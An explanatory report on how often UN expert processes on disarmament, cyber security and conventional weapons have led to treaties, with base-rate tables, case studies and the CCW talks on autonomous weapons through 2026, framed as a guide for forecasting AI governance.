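# How often UN expert processes turn into treaties, and what that implies for AI governance

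## What are UN expert processes, and when has one turned into a treaty?

When governments have no common rules for a problem, they often begin by asking a group of experts at the United Nations to study it. They have done this for nuclear testing, small arms, cyberattacks, weapons in outer space and autonomous weapons. In 2025 the General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote, created a scientific panel on artificial intelligence. Some of these processes have ended in a treaty, which legally binds the states that join it. Others have ended in a declaration or voluntary norms, which are not legally binding, and some have produced only a report.

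When the UN announces a new body, forecasters have little evidence about whether a treaty will follow, because its members have not met and most governments have not committed themselves. They can look at the record of earlier bodies, but nobody appears to have published a count of how many led to treaties. This may be because counting is difficult when bodies with the same name do different work and states often adopt a treaty in a different forum from the one where experts first studied the subject.

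### Who sits on each body, and what it may decide

The usual first step on a new security question is to set up a group of governmental experts (GGE). UN members commonly use such a group to study the subject and make recommendations that could inform a later negotiation, according to *UN GGE and UN OEWG*, a guide to the UN's cyber talks from the foundation ICT4Peace. The Secretary-General invites a limited number of countries, taking geographical balance into account, and each appoints an expert. The groups in *United Nations Groups of Governmental Experts (GGE)*, an overview from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, range from 10 experts on disarmament education to 28 on the arms trade. The cyber group of 2019–21 had 25, including experts from all five permanent members of the Security Council, and met behind closed doors, according to *Responsible State Behavior in Cyberspace*,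 an analysis from the American Society of International Law.

Sources differ on whether the experts speak for themselves or for their governments. Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes* says members of the cyber groups take part in a personal capacity. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), who work at the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), write in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* that the groups formally advise the Secretary-General but increasingly serve as negotiating forums between governments, partly because the regular disarmament bodies have long been deadlocked. The cyber talks support their account. When the 2016–17 group ended without a report, the explanations came from the US State Department and the Cuban delegation, who were arguing over how states may respond to a cyberattack.

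These groups decide by consensus, which means that no member formally objects. This is weaker than unanimity, since a state can dislike parts of a text and still let it through. In July 2025, for example, the United States let the final report of a UN working group on cybersecurity pass but dissociated itself from four passages because of references to gender and to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Consensus also lets a single member block a report, and Ebo and Prizeman note that individual experts have done so.

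The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, also uses the name "group of governmental experts", but for a much larger body. Every party to the convention belongs to its group on autonomous weapons, and UNODA's *Meetings of the Group of Governmental Experts* says that other states, international organisations, academics and civil society may attend.

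Any UN member state may join an open-ended working group. Digital Watch's *Breaking down the OEWG's legacy* calls the format the most open at the UN and says observer states, intergovernmental organisations and accredited non-governmental organisations can attend public meetings. But by ASIL's count, only 68 states took part in adopting the first cyber working group's report in March 2021. Each group's decision rule depends on its mandate, which creates the group and sets what it may do. The General Assembly told the cyber working group of 2021–25 to act by consensus, but it asked an earlier group on nuclear disarmament only for its "best endeavours to reach general agreement".

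Expert groups and working groups mostly make recommendations. Treaties are drafted by a negotiating committee, which may be called a preparatory committee, ad hoc committee or intergovernmental negotiating committee. A diplomatic conference, to which governments send delegates with formal credentials, can then settle the text. By the time of the United Nations' *Analytical Review of the Process* (1985), these conferences had adopted more UN treaties than any other organ, and most had worked from a draft prepared by another body. By default they decide by a two-thirds majority, though states can choose consensus instead. The General Assembly can also adopt a treaty itself.

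Scientific panels are the UN expert processes furthest removed from treaty negotiation. Their members assess evidence, and governments decide elsewhere what to do about it. UNODA's list of expert groups, which goes back to 1958, includes a 1988 study of the climatic effects of nuclear war. The best-known panel today, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, assesses research, but states negotiated the 1992 climate convention in a separate committee.

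### From study to binding treaty

The UN's review of its own treaty-making began in 1977, when seven states, including Australia, Kenya and Mexico, asked whether its methods could be more efficient. The Secretariat gathered accounts from 13 UN offices and 25 other organisations, completed its report in 1980 and published it in 1985. By then states had concluded some 200 treaties through the UN, by many different routes. The report's drafters thought they could generalise only that treaty-making there almost always takes several stages. A body with restricted membership starts the work, and one about as broad as the treaty's likely membership finishes it.

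According to the review, the UN lacks a procedure that starts on a given date and yields a finished text, with fair predictability, two to four years later. By comparison, the International Labour Organization takes a labour convention through two rounds of discussion in up to 30 months, and the Hague Conference on Private International Law works on a cycle of slightly over four years. The review's explanation is that states tend to set up a separate organisation for any field in which they expect to make many treaties. This leaves the UN with broad and contentious subjects, such as disarmament and human rights, and a membership with little in common. A forecaster can therefore expect that when the Labour Organization's governing body puts a convention on the agenda, a finished convention will usually follow. The General Assembly often starts tentatively, then strengthens or weakens the effort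 at later sessions as reports come in.

The Arms Trade Treaty, which sets common standards for the international trade in conventional weapons, went through every stage in order, according to *Arms Trade Treaty*, a chronology from the disarmament monitoring project Reaching Critical Will. The first stage was study, in which the General Assembly asked experts to examine the feasibility, scope and draft parameters of a treaty. The experts met in 2008 and reached no firm conclusion on any of those points, according to the Small Arms Survey (2009), a research project in Geneva. They agreed only that discussions should continue. Their inconclusive report was a poor guide to the treaty's prospects.

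Study mandates vary in how close they come to a treaty. Among the furthest is the December 2024 mandate for up to 25 experts to prepare a new study of nuclear-weapon-free zones, according to UNODA. A group on tracing illicit small arms, which met in 2002–03, had to report on whether an international instrument was feasible. Its members agreed at the outset that negotiating one was not their job, and they ended by recommending that states do so. A group on fissile material, the uranium and plutonium for nuclear weapons, came closer still, because its task was to suggest what could "contribute to but not negotiate" a ban on production. The word "treaty" in a mandate is therefore weak evidence of how close a group's work is to a treaty, and the verb used with it is stronger evidence.

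The stage after study is a discussion mandate, which lets a wider group of states talk without having to produce a text. According to a United Nations (2009) summary, the arms trade working group was to consider which elements of the experts' report might win consensus for inclusion in an "eventual legally binding treaty". A year later the General Assembly dropped the word "eventual" and mandated a four-week conference in 2012 "to elaborate a legally binding instrument" (quoted in Brahma, 2012, *The Arms Trade Treaty*). The working group's remaining sessions became a preparatory committee for that conference. The United States, which had cast the only vote against the earlier resolutions, voted for this one after the Obama administration took office.

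South Africa's foreign ministry, DIRCO, defines adoption as the act by which the negotiating states settle the form and content of a treaty. States negotiated the arms trade treaty at two conferences that required consensus. Iran, North Korea and Syria objected in March 2013, so supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote.

Adopting a treaty does not bind any state to it, and states next sign it. If the treaty requires ratification, a state that has signed is not yet bound by its terms, but it must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, according to the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Ratification is a state's formal consent to be bound, and it often depends on a vote in the national parliament. As the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) explains, the ratifying state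 lodges its consent with a depositary, normally the Secretary-General for treaties that states adopt at the UN. The treaty begins to bind the states that have joined it when it enters into force, which for the Arms Trade Treaty required 50 ratifications and a further 90 days.

| Stage | What states did on the arms trade | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Experts from 28 countries met three times | February–August 2008 | NTI |
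| Discussion mandate | General Assembly created a working group, 133 votes to 1, with 19 abstentions | 24 December 2008 | United Nations |
| Negotiating mandate | General Assembly called a conference to write a treaty, 153 votes to 1, with 19 abstentions | 2 December 2009 | Reaching Critical Will; date from Brahma |
| Adoption | General Assembly adopted the text, 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions | 2 April 2013 | Ebo and Prizeman |
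| Signature | 67 states signed on the opening day | 3 June 2013 | NTI |
| Entry into force | Treaty began to bind its parties | 24 December 2014 | Reaching Critical Will |

Few subjects move through the stages this neatly, and some skip the early ones. In December 1946 the General Assembly asked for studies towards a draft convention on genocide. The Secretariat wrote a draft with the help of three law professors, a committee of seven states wrote another in five weeks, and the Assembly adopted the convention in December 1948. The United Nations review sets out this sequence resolution by resolution.

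On some subjects, states adopt a declaration before a treaty. The same review found a tendency in human rights to agree on non-binding principles first and a convention afterwards, as with the Universal Declaration of 1948 and the two human rights covenants of 1966. The review also expected declarations on torture and on the rights of the child to lead to conventions, which followed in 1984 and 1989. But the General Assembly also set aside draft conventions on freedom of information and religious intolerance until it could consider declarations, and neither draft has become a treaty. When states adopt a declaration, an observer may be unable to tell whether a treaty will follow.

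### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is the share of similar past cases in which an outcome occurred. The reference class is the set of cases the forecaster counts as similar enough to use. The main difficulty is choosing this class.

Suppose that states have set up 20 expert groups on new weapons, of which 3 led to a treaty, 12 ended without one and 5 are still running. The base rate among the 15 finished groups is 20%. Suppose also that 4 of those 15 later received a negotiating mandate, and that all three treaties came from those four. The rate is then 3 in 4, or 75%, for groups that received a mandate and zero for the other 11.

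All of these figures are correct, but they measure different things. When the General Assembly announces an expert group, a forecaster does not know whether a negotiating mandate will follow. The chance of a treaty is therefore the chance of a mandate multiplied by the chance of states then agreeing a treaty: 4/15 × 3/4 = 3/15, the same 20% as before. The 75% applies only if there is a mandate, and it rests on four cases, so one different outcome would have made it 50% or 100%. A narrow class fits the new case better but gives a less reliable estimate because it contains fewer cases.

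Leaving out the five open cases assumes that they will turn out like the finished ones. Counting them as failures gives a rate of 3 in 20, or 15%. The UN rarely closes a process formally. The Conference on Disarmament, the standing forum in Geneva for disarmament negotiations, has held no substantive negotiation for more than 25 years but remains open. If failing processes tend to stay open like this, the rate among finished cases will overstate the true rate.

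### How the count works

A case here is a single mandate or a continuous series of mandates on one subject. In the cyber talks, the first expert group finished without a substantive report, and the General Assembly renewed the mandate five times between 2009 and 2021, according to Diplo's *OEWG and Cybersecurity Negotiations* (2025). Two working groups overlapped with and then followed the experts, and a permanent Global Mechanism now continues the work. Counting each group separately would record eight failures instead of one continuing process. It would also miss that the 2008 arms trade expert group, which produced no treaty itself, was the first step in a process that did.

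Successive groups with the same task count as one case, even if there is a gap between their mandates. For example, UNODA lists a group that met in 2018–19 to recommend "substantial elements" of a binding instrument against an arms race in outer space. According to UNODA, the General Assembly gave a new group the same task in nearly the same words for 2023 and 2024.

A process counts as a success, or conversion, if states adopted a treaty on the subject it was set up to consider. Entry into force would be a stricter test, but it depends on national parliaments and on thresholds that the negotiators choose, so it measures something other than whether the UN process delivered a text. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the General Assembly adopted in 1996, therefore counts as a success even though it has never entered into force. Adoption also does not show that a treaty is any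 good. The UN's reviewers thought quality could be measured only subjectively, by how quickly states ratify.

Political instruments go in a separate column, though they can come from processes that were meant to produce treaties. Ebo and Prizeman recall that the 2001 UN conference on small arms was initially meant to negotiate a binding instrument, but it adopted a political Programme of Action. A note marks cases where states gave up on one forum and concluded a treaty in another, as they did outside the CCW on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, because a forecaster may care about the treaty, the forum or both. Open cases are also marked, including the cyber talks, which have produced no treaty so far.

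Each case has up to three dates: the first expert meeting, the negotiating mandate and the adoption of the treaty. The count starts at the first meeting rather than the first proposal because the UN's reviewers observed that a proposal can always be traced further back, and they saw no sign that its origin affects what follows. For the Arms Trade Treaty, the dates are 11 February 2008, 2 December 2009 and 2 April 2013, so about 22 months passed between the first meeting and the mandate, and 40 between the mandate and the treaty. If no expert group met before the negotiators did, the first date is blank.

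## How often have UN groups of governmental experts led to treaties?

UN expert groups on disarmament have worked on 45 subjects since 1958, and states have adopted a treaty on five of them, or 11%. The five are nuclear testing, chemical and biological weapons, napalm, a nuclear-weapon-free zone in Africa and the arms trade. Six other subjects led to a political instrument, three are still open, and 31 led to neither. Half the subjects led to a treaty when the experts' task mentioned a possible agreement, compared with about one in twenty when it did not.

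### Building the list

The count starts from UNODA's online list of expert groups, which has 49 headings. The list gives each report's title, date and document number but not its outcome, and some headings overlap. Napalm appears twice, with the same report under both. Three headings deal with investigating alleged chemical attacks, so they count as one subject. The 2003 report on tracing is listed under small arms but counts separately because it had its own mandate and outcome. The count leaves out the heading on autonomous weapons because it belongs to the CCW, whose groups work differently.

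UNODA's list also has gaps. The United Nations' series of expert studies, now 36 volumes long, includes three subjects missing from the list: a satellite monitoring agency, nuclear deterrence and a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East. NTI describes another missing group, on illicit arms brokering. The list has the most gaps after 2019. According to UNODA, later groups worked on cyber security in 2019–21 and surplus ammunition in 2020. Another group worked on outer space weapons in 2023–24, and a second group on verifying nuclear disarmament was active in 2023. These later groups all returned to subjects already on the list, so they don't change the totals of 45 subjects and five treaties.

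Deciding which studies to merge into one subject is partly a matter of judgement. For example, general studies of nuclear weapons count as one subject, while three studies of security concepts count as three. Different choices would change the overall rate only slightly, to 12.5% with 40 subjects or 10% with 50.

A subject counts as political if states adopted a named instrument or a standing arrangement that asks them to do something, such as report their arms imports. This strict test excludes the recommendations on confidence-building in outer space that the UN Disarmament Commission agreed in 2023, which drew on an expert report, according to UNODA. A subject counts as open if states still have a working forum for discussing or negotiating commitments on it, so a new study is not enough.

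| Outcome | Subject (year of first expert report) | What followed | Source for the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Detecting nuclear tests (1958) | Partial test ban, 1963 | UNODA |
| Treaty | Chemical and biological weapons (1969) | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | UNODA |
| Treaty | Napalm and other incendiary weapons (1972) | CCW protocol, 1980 | UNODA |
| Treaty | African nuclear-weapon-free zone (1992) | Treaty of Pelindaba, 1996 | UNODA |
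| Treaty | Arms trade (2008) | Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | UNODA |
| Political | Military budgets (1975) | Voluntary reports on spending | UNODA |
| Political | Alleged chemical attacks (1981) | Secretary-General's investigation mechanism | UNODA |
| Political | Arms transfers (1991) | UN Register of Conventional Arms | UNODA |
| Political | Small arms (1997) | Programme of Action, 2001 | UNODA |
| Political | Ammunition (1999) | Global Framework, 2023 | UNODA |
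| Political | Tracing small arms (2003) | International Tracing Instrument, 2005 | NTI |
| Open | Middle East nuclear-weapon-free zone (1990) | Recurring UN conference | United Nations |
| Open | Cyber security (2005) | Voluntary norms and a permanent forum | UNODA |
| Open | Arms race in outer space (2019) | Open-ended working group | UNODA |
| Neither (11) | Nuclear weapons in general (1967), nuclear technology for developing countries (1969), South Africa's nuclear capability (1980), Israel's nuclear armament (1981), Israel's attack on Iraqi nuclear sites (1983), unilateral disarmament (1984), nuclear-weapon-free zones in general (1985), deterrence (1986), climatic effects of nuclear war (1988), fissile material (2015), verifying nuclear disarmament (2019) | Studies only | UNODA; United Nations for deterrence |
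| Neither (7) | Surprise attack (1959), regional disarmament (1980), conventional disarmament (1984), military research (1985), naval arms (1985), missiles (2002), arms brokering (2007) | Studies only | UNODA; NTI for brokering |
| Neither (7) | Disarmament and international security (1981), confidence-building (1981), satellite monitoring agency (1981), concepts of security (1985), verification in general (1990), defensive security (1992), confidence-building in space (1993) | Studies only | UNODA; United Nations for satellites |
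| Neither (6) | Economic consequences of the arms race (1962), disarmament and development (1979), disarmament institutions (1981), World Disarmament Campaign (1981), military resources for the environment (1991), disarmament education (2002) | Studies only | UNODA |

### How much credit the experts deserve

An expert group may contribute little to the treaty that follows it. Of the five treaties, experts contributed most to the one creating the African nuclear-weapon-free zone. They were asked to examine the "modalities and elements" of a treaty, and then drafted the text with the Organisation of African Unity, whose leaders approved it in 1995. States signed it the next year. However, South Africa, the only African state with nuclear weapons, had already removed the main obstacle by giving them up and joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991.

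The arms trade experts' report was inconclusive, but it became the starting point for the working group that followed. The 1972 expert report on napalm led less directly to the CCW protocol on incendiary weapons, which came eight years later, after the Red Cross had twice convened government experts. The protocol limits the use of these weapons near civilians but does not ban napalm.

In December 1968 the General Assembly asked for a study of the effects of chemical and biological weapons. Britain had already proposed dealing with biological weapons separately, and negotiators in Geneva did so in the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. A treaty on chemical weapons did not open for signature until 1993. The study gave diplomats an agreed account of the dangers, but designing a treaty was not the experts' task.

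The 1958 conference on detecting nuclear tests is the weakest case in the count. The nuclear powers and their allies arranged it among themselves and sent its report to the General Assembly. The experts thought that a network of control posts could detect most violations of a test ban. Governments could not agree on inspections, and the 1963 treaty avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests, which are the hardest to detect from a distance. Without this conference and its companion conference on surprise attack, the rate would be 4 in 43, or 9%.

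A more generous count could include the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the General Assembly approved eight months after UN experts reported on the effects and spread of nuclear weapons in October 1967. This count excludes it because negotiators had been working on the treaty since 1965. If only the African zone and the arms trade counted as successes, where the expert group was a recognisable step towards the text, the rate would be 2 in 45, or 4%.

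### How the choice of cases changes the rate

| What the count includes | Cases | Treaties | Rate | Rate without open cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects since 1958 | 45 | 5 | 11% | 12% (5 of 42) |
| Subjects where the task mentioned an agreement or instrument | 6 | 3 | 50% | 60% (3 of 5) |
| Subjects first reported on since 1990 | 18 | 2 | 11% | 13% (2 of 15) |
| Subjects since 1990 where the task mentioned an agreement or instrument | 5 | 2 | 40% | 50% (2 of 4) |
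| Every group since 1990, counted separately | About 50 | 2 | 4% | 5% (2 of about 41) |

Starting the count in 1990 makes almost no difference to the rate. States adopted treaties on 3 of the 27 subjects that experts first reported on before then, which is also 11%. There are too few cases to rule out a change, since one more treaty after 1990 would have raised the later rate to 17%.

The wording of the experts' task matters much more. The six subjects in the second row are nuclear tests, the African zone, the arms trade, tracing, fissile material and outer space, and their mandates or titles mention an agreement, a treaty or an instrument. Only two of the other 39 subjects led to a treaty: napalm, and chemical and biological weapons. Experts had reported on both by 1972. No subject they have reported on since then has led to a treaty unless their task mentioned an agreement.

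Governments usually ask experts about a treaty after its supporters have gathered votes, so the word "treaty" in a General Assembly resolution is mainly a sign of existing support and does not necessarily make a treaty likely. The arms trade group, for example, came from a 2006 resolution that passed by an overwhelming majority. Forecasters can still use the wording, but the 50% rate rests on six cases, and one different outcome would make it 33% or 67%. It is also unclear which cases to count. A Middle East zone would need a treaty and a satellite agency would need a founding agreement, but the experts studied only measures to support the zone and the implications of the agency. Including both subjects lowers the rate to 3 in 8, or 38%.

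Counting each group separately gives the lowest figure because states often reconvene experts on the same subject. At least nine of the 50 groups since 1990 dealt with the arms register. This count might suit a forecaster who wants to know whether a newly announced group will itself lead to a treaty, but it treats a routine review of reporting forms as a failed attempt at a treaty.

### Small arms and the arms register

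Experts reported on small arms in 1997, 1999 and 2001. The UN conference of July 2001 was the natural place for a treaty, but states adopted a political agreement, the Programme of Action, instead. A few weeks earlier, states had adopted a binding protocol on firearms trafficking, but it came from a separate committee on organised crime, so the count does not credit it to the small arms experts. Counting it would raise the overall rate to 6 in 45, or 13%.

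The same conference's Programme of Action also recommended a study of whether states could develop an international instrument for tracing illicit weapons to their source. The 23 countries that appointed experts included China, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to NTI, the group, led by the Indian ambassador Rakesh Sood, examined the marking of weapons, record-keeping and cooperation between governments. In June 2003 the group recommended negotiations on an instrument.

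Governments disagreed over whether the text should be legally binding, and the negotiations produced a political instrument rather than a treaty. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2005. It asks states to mark weapons, keep records and answer requests for help with tracing. The experts' mandate had mentioned only "an international instrument", which could be binding or non-binding, whereas the arms trade experts had to consider a "legally binding instrument". Forecasters who treat the two phrases as equivalent will overestimate the chance of a treaty.

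The group on illicit brokering in small arms, with experts from 25 states, met between November 2006 and June 2007. It agreed on the first common description of illicit brokering and suggested optional elements for national laws. States have not adopted an instrument devoted to the subject.

Political instruments can also meet resistance after adoption. The first review conference on the Programme of Action, in 2006, ended without an outcome document because states disagreed about civilian ownership and transfers to non-state groups. In 2018 two states objected to paragraphs on ammunition, which led to the programme's first votes on substance. States then adopted a separate Global Framework on ammunition in 2023, but Russia and Belarus dissociated themselves from it. According to Ebo and Prizeman, Russia said in 2025 that it did not consider itself bound by the framework and did not intend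 to comply with it.

Experts can help develop voluntary measures when states do not want a treaty, as they have with the arms register. The register records transfers in seven categories of major weapons, and expert groups review it every few years. The 2003 group lowered the reporting threshold for artillery from 100 to 75 millimetres and added portable anti-aircraft missiles. By that year, 164 states had taken part at least once, and a record 126 had reported on the previous year's transfers. In 2009 the experts could not agree to add small arms or combat drones.

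### Fissile material

States had a mandate to negotiate a ban on producing fissile material for weapons 19 years before they convened an expert group on the subject. The General Assembly called by consensus for a treaty in December 1993. The Canadian ambassador Gerald Shannon consulted the members of the Conference on Disarmament, and in March 1995 they agreed to set up a negotiating committee. The committee never began work, according to NTI's *Proposed Fissile Material (Cut-off) Treaty (FMCT)*. The conference appointed another committee in 1998 but failed to agree a programme of work the next year, and that committee did not meet again.

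The dispute is about existing stocks. A ban on future production would leave each country with the material it already has, and Pakistan argues that this would "lock in the advantage" of states with larger stockpiles. Its main concern is India. The Shannon mandate left the question open by allowing any delegation to raise past production during the talks. That secured agreement on the mandate in 1995, but Pakistan later refused to start talks without a commitment to deal with stocks. Because the conference works by consensus, Pakistan's refusal blocked the talks.

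In 2012 Canada proposed an expert group as a way around the deadlock. States approved the proposal by 166 votes to 1, with 21 abstentions. Experts from 25 states met in Geneva in 2014 and 2015, under a mandate that barred them from negotiating. In their report, they agreed that a treaty should be legally binding and verifiable, and that the 1995 mandate was still the best basis for talks. Pakistan's delegate called the report the product of an "ill-conceived experiment" and would not accept its findings. India and Pakistan both argued that a treaty that excluded past production would do nothing for disarmament.

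A preparatory group of experts met in 2017 and 2018 and again recommended negotiations on a fissile material cut-off treaty. Canada, Germany and the Netherlands regularly bring a resolution on the treaty to the General Assembly, according to a working paper from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. A group of nuclear-armed and non-nuclear governments that support the treaty held another ministerial meeting in September 2025 (United Nations, *The Friends of Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty (FMCT) Ministerial Meeting*, 2025). Negotiations have still not begun.

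The arms trade process ran in the opposite order, with experts first and a mandate 22 months later. The order is useful for forecasting because an expert group created after a negotiation has stalled may be a sign that supporters have no better option. The large majority in 2012 was also a poor guide to whether negotiations would begin, because a single objection could block them in the forum that had to decide.

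### Missiles and outer space

Three panels worked on missiles between 2001 and 2008. The first, with 22 experts, produced a report in 2002, the second failed to reach consensus in 2004, and the third agreed on a report in 2008. None of the panels led to an instrument. In November 2002 a group of states adopted a political code of conduct on ballistic missiles in The Hague, but they did so outside the UN process, so it is not counted as a result of the panels' work.

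The UN expert groups on outer space of 1993 and 2013 studied confidence-building measures, such as sharing information about space activities. The groups of 2018–19 and 2023–24 had the harder task of recommending elements of a binding treaty to prevent an arms race in space. The 2018–19 group could not agree on a substantive report. When the General Assembly created the 2023–24 group, it specified that the group would work by consensus and "without prejudice to national positions in future negotiations", according to UNODA. Governments could therefore agree to a recommendation without committing themselves to it later, so agreement in such a group is weaker evidence that they would accept a treaty. An open-ended working group has since taken over the subject and is due to run until 2028.

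### Cyber security

The cyber groups are the longest series of expert talks on a new technology. Six met between 2004 and 2021. The first could not agree on whether to emphasise military threats, or whether its work should cover the content of information as well as the networks that carry it. According to NTI, the 2010 group recommended ways to reduce misunderstandings between states, and the 2013 group agreed that international law, including the UN Charter, applies in cyberspace. The 2015 group added a set of voluntary norms, and the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by them. Earlier resolutions had only taken note of the experts' reports.

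After the 2017 group ended without a report, the General Assembly created both a sixth expert group and a working group open to all UN members. A second working group ran from 2021 to July 2025 and ended by agreeing on a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism. The General Assembly endorsed it in resolution 80/16, according to UNODA. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes the mechanism as a permanent forum for discussions led by states.

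The Global Mechanism held an organisational session in March 2026 and elected El Salvador as chair for two years, according to Global Partners Digital (2026). At its first full session, on 20–24 July, Russia called for legally binding agreements, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) by NAMIB, a Russian information-security association. Other states think the existing norms are sufficient and want governments to carry them out. States have disagreed about this since the talks began, and EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* concludes that making the forum permanent has moved the disagreement to a new venue without resolving it. The new forum also works by consensus.

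In July, states disagreed even about procedure. The chair named four states to lead two thematic groups, one on threats to critical infrastructure and the other on helping countries build their defences. Nicaragua and Venezuela were among those arguing that members should have elected or explicitly approved the leaders, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. States also blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that had applied to attend. Any one state could block an applicant without giving a reason.

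A separate negotiation produced a binding UN treaty on computer crime, the Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. Russia initiated it and plans to ratify it with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion,’*. The treaty deals with offences such as hacking and fraud, whereas the expert groups dealt with how states behave towards one another. Counting it as a success for the expert groups would raise the overall rate to 13%, but a different committee wrote it under a different mandate.

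In 22 years the cyber talks have produced eleven voluntary norms, a directory of national contact points and a permanent forum, but no treaty. The forum's permanence may make a treaty less likely in the near term. EU Cyber Direct points out that the working group's expiring mandate had pushed states to agree on texts, and that a permanent body lacks this pressure. It expects the forum to spend its first years on practical matters, such as making the contact directory useful in a crisis. The forum's two thematic groups are due to first meet on 7–11 December 2026, and states will hold a review conference in its fifth year.

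## What became of the expert groups on conventional weapons, including autonomous weapons?

Parties to the CCW have finished expert work on five kinds of weapon. Three led to protocols: blinding lasers, landmines and explosive remnants of war (unexploded and abandoned munitions). The parties failed to agree on the other two, anti-vehicle mines and cluster munitions. Expert work on a sixth subject, autonomous weapons, continues. In November 2026 the parties told those experts to write an instrument by 2028, but put off deciding whether it should be legally binding.

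UN expert groups overall led to a treaty on only 11% of their subjects. The CCW probably does better because its founders meant it to grow by adding protocols, so governments tend to raise a weapon there when some of them already want new rules. But the parties have not adopted a new protocol since 2003 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

### The five finished subjects

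In 1993 France asked for a conference to review the convention, mainly because the 1980 protocol on mines had done little to protect civilians. Experts met four times between February 1994 and January 1995 to prepare changes to that protocol, and could also consider new protocols. Sweden and other governments used this opening to propose banning laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. The Review Conference adopted the ban in October 1995, and diplomats often cite it as a case where states outlawed a weapon before anyone had used it. By May 2026, 111 states had joined the laser protocol, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report on the latest conference.

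The conference took longer to agree on landmines. It failed to do so in 1995 and met again in Geneva, where its last session ran from 22 April to 3 May 1996, according to the UN's *Draft final Declaration* (1996). That session ended with a revised mines protocol that restricted anti-personnel mines without banning them. Dissatisfied governments concluded a ban outside the CCW the following year.

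The next Review Conference, in December 2001, created one group of experts to discuss ways to deal with explosive remnants of war and to explore further the issue of mines other than anti-personnel mines, which are mostly anti-vehicle mines. A year later the parties told the experts to move from discussing explosive remnants to negotiating "an instrument" on measures to take after a conflict. The parties adopted a protocol in November 2003.

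The parties never gave the experts a mandate to negotiate on anti-vehicle mines. From 2003 they asked them only to consider the proposals and make recommendations. Supporters of new rules wanted the mines to be detectable and to stop working after a set time, but Russia and China resisted this. The experts held their fifteenth session from 28 August to 6 September 2006, according to the UN's *Procedural Report* (2006). The Review Conference that November could not agree on a protocol.

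Cluster munitions scatter many small bomblets, some of which fail to explode. In November 2007 the parties told experts to "negotiate a proposal" on the harm these weapons cause, while balancing military and humanitarian considerations. Four years of talks produced a draft protocol that would have banned only older models. It failed at the Review Conference of November 2011, largely because many governments had already accepted a much wider ban outside the CCW and thought the draft would weaken it. These governments wanted stricter rules, unlike the objectors on anti-vehicle mines, who wanted looser ones.

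| Subject | What the parties asked the experts to do | Years | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Prepare a review conference and consider new protocols | 1994–95 | Protocol, October 1995 | 日本時事新聞 |
| Landmines | Prepare changes to the 1980 mines protocol | 1994–95 | Revised protocol, May 1996 | UN |
| Explosive remnants of war | Discuss (2001), then negotiate an instrument (2002) | 2002–03 | Protocol, November 2003 | Løvold |
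| Anti-vehicle mines | Explore (2001), then make recommendations (2003) | 2002–06 | None | Parties' decisions, 2001 and 2003 |
| Cluster munitions | Negotiate a proposal (2007) | 2007–11 | None | Parties' decision, 2007 |
| Autonomous weapons | Formulate elements (2023), then elaborate an instrument (2026) | 2017– | Open | 日本時事新聞 |

The table leaves out the expert group attached to the revised mines protocol. It reviews how the protocol is working and has discussed improvised bombs, but the parties did not ask it for a new treaty.

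The 60% rate depends on which cases are counted and how. The same experts prepared the protocols on lasers and landmines, and counting the two protocols as one case lowers the rate to 2 in 4, or 50%. Counting autonomous weapons as a failure gives 3 in 6, also 50%. A forecaster who thinks that relations between the major powers have changed the CCW's prospects might use only the two subjects the CCW has finished since 2003, neither of which led to a protocol.

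The wording of the mandates partly explains the pattern. In all three successes, the parties had asked the experts either to negotiate or to prepare a text for a conference that could adopt it. The talks on cluster munitions had the same kind of mandate but failed, so such mandates have led to a protocol in three cases out of four. Among the subjects on which work has ended, anti-vehicle mines are the only one where the experts could only make recommendations.

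Explosive remnants and anti-vehicle mines are useful to compare because the same group took up both at the same time, under the same consensus rule. The parties moved to negotiation only on explosive remnants. As with the UN groups, the stronger mandate may only have reflected support that already existed. The protocol on explosive remnants deals mainly with clearing up after a war and bans no weapon, so it asked less of the major military powers.

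None of the mandates to negotiate used the word "protocol". The experts on explosive remnants of war had to negotiate "an instrument", and the result was binding. This matters for autonomous weapons because in 2026 the parties also chose the word "instrument", but left out "negotiate".

### Autonomous weapons from 2014 to September 2026

An autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without further human action. CCW parties held three informal expert meetings on such weapons between 2014 and 2016. In December 2016, the Fifth Review Conference created a formal group of governmental experts, according to the UN's *Final report* (2025). The group first met in November 2017. It has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

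The group's first notable result was a list of eleven guiding principles, which the parties endorsed in 2019. One was that humans remain responsible for decisions to use a weapon. By the Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, many governments wanted to negotiate a treaty, but the parties agreed only to continue the group's work. Its new task was to consider proposals and elaborate "possible measures".

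In 2023 the parties gave the group a more specific mandate, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The experts would work out what an instrument might contain but leave open whether it would be legally binding. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, later described the group's method to a preparatory meeting for the 2026 conference, according to an automatic transcript in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. During the second session of 2024 he put forward a "rolling text", a single draft that he revised as governments commented. The group spent 30 days in formal meetings on it over three years, alongside many informal consultations.

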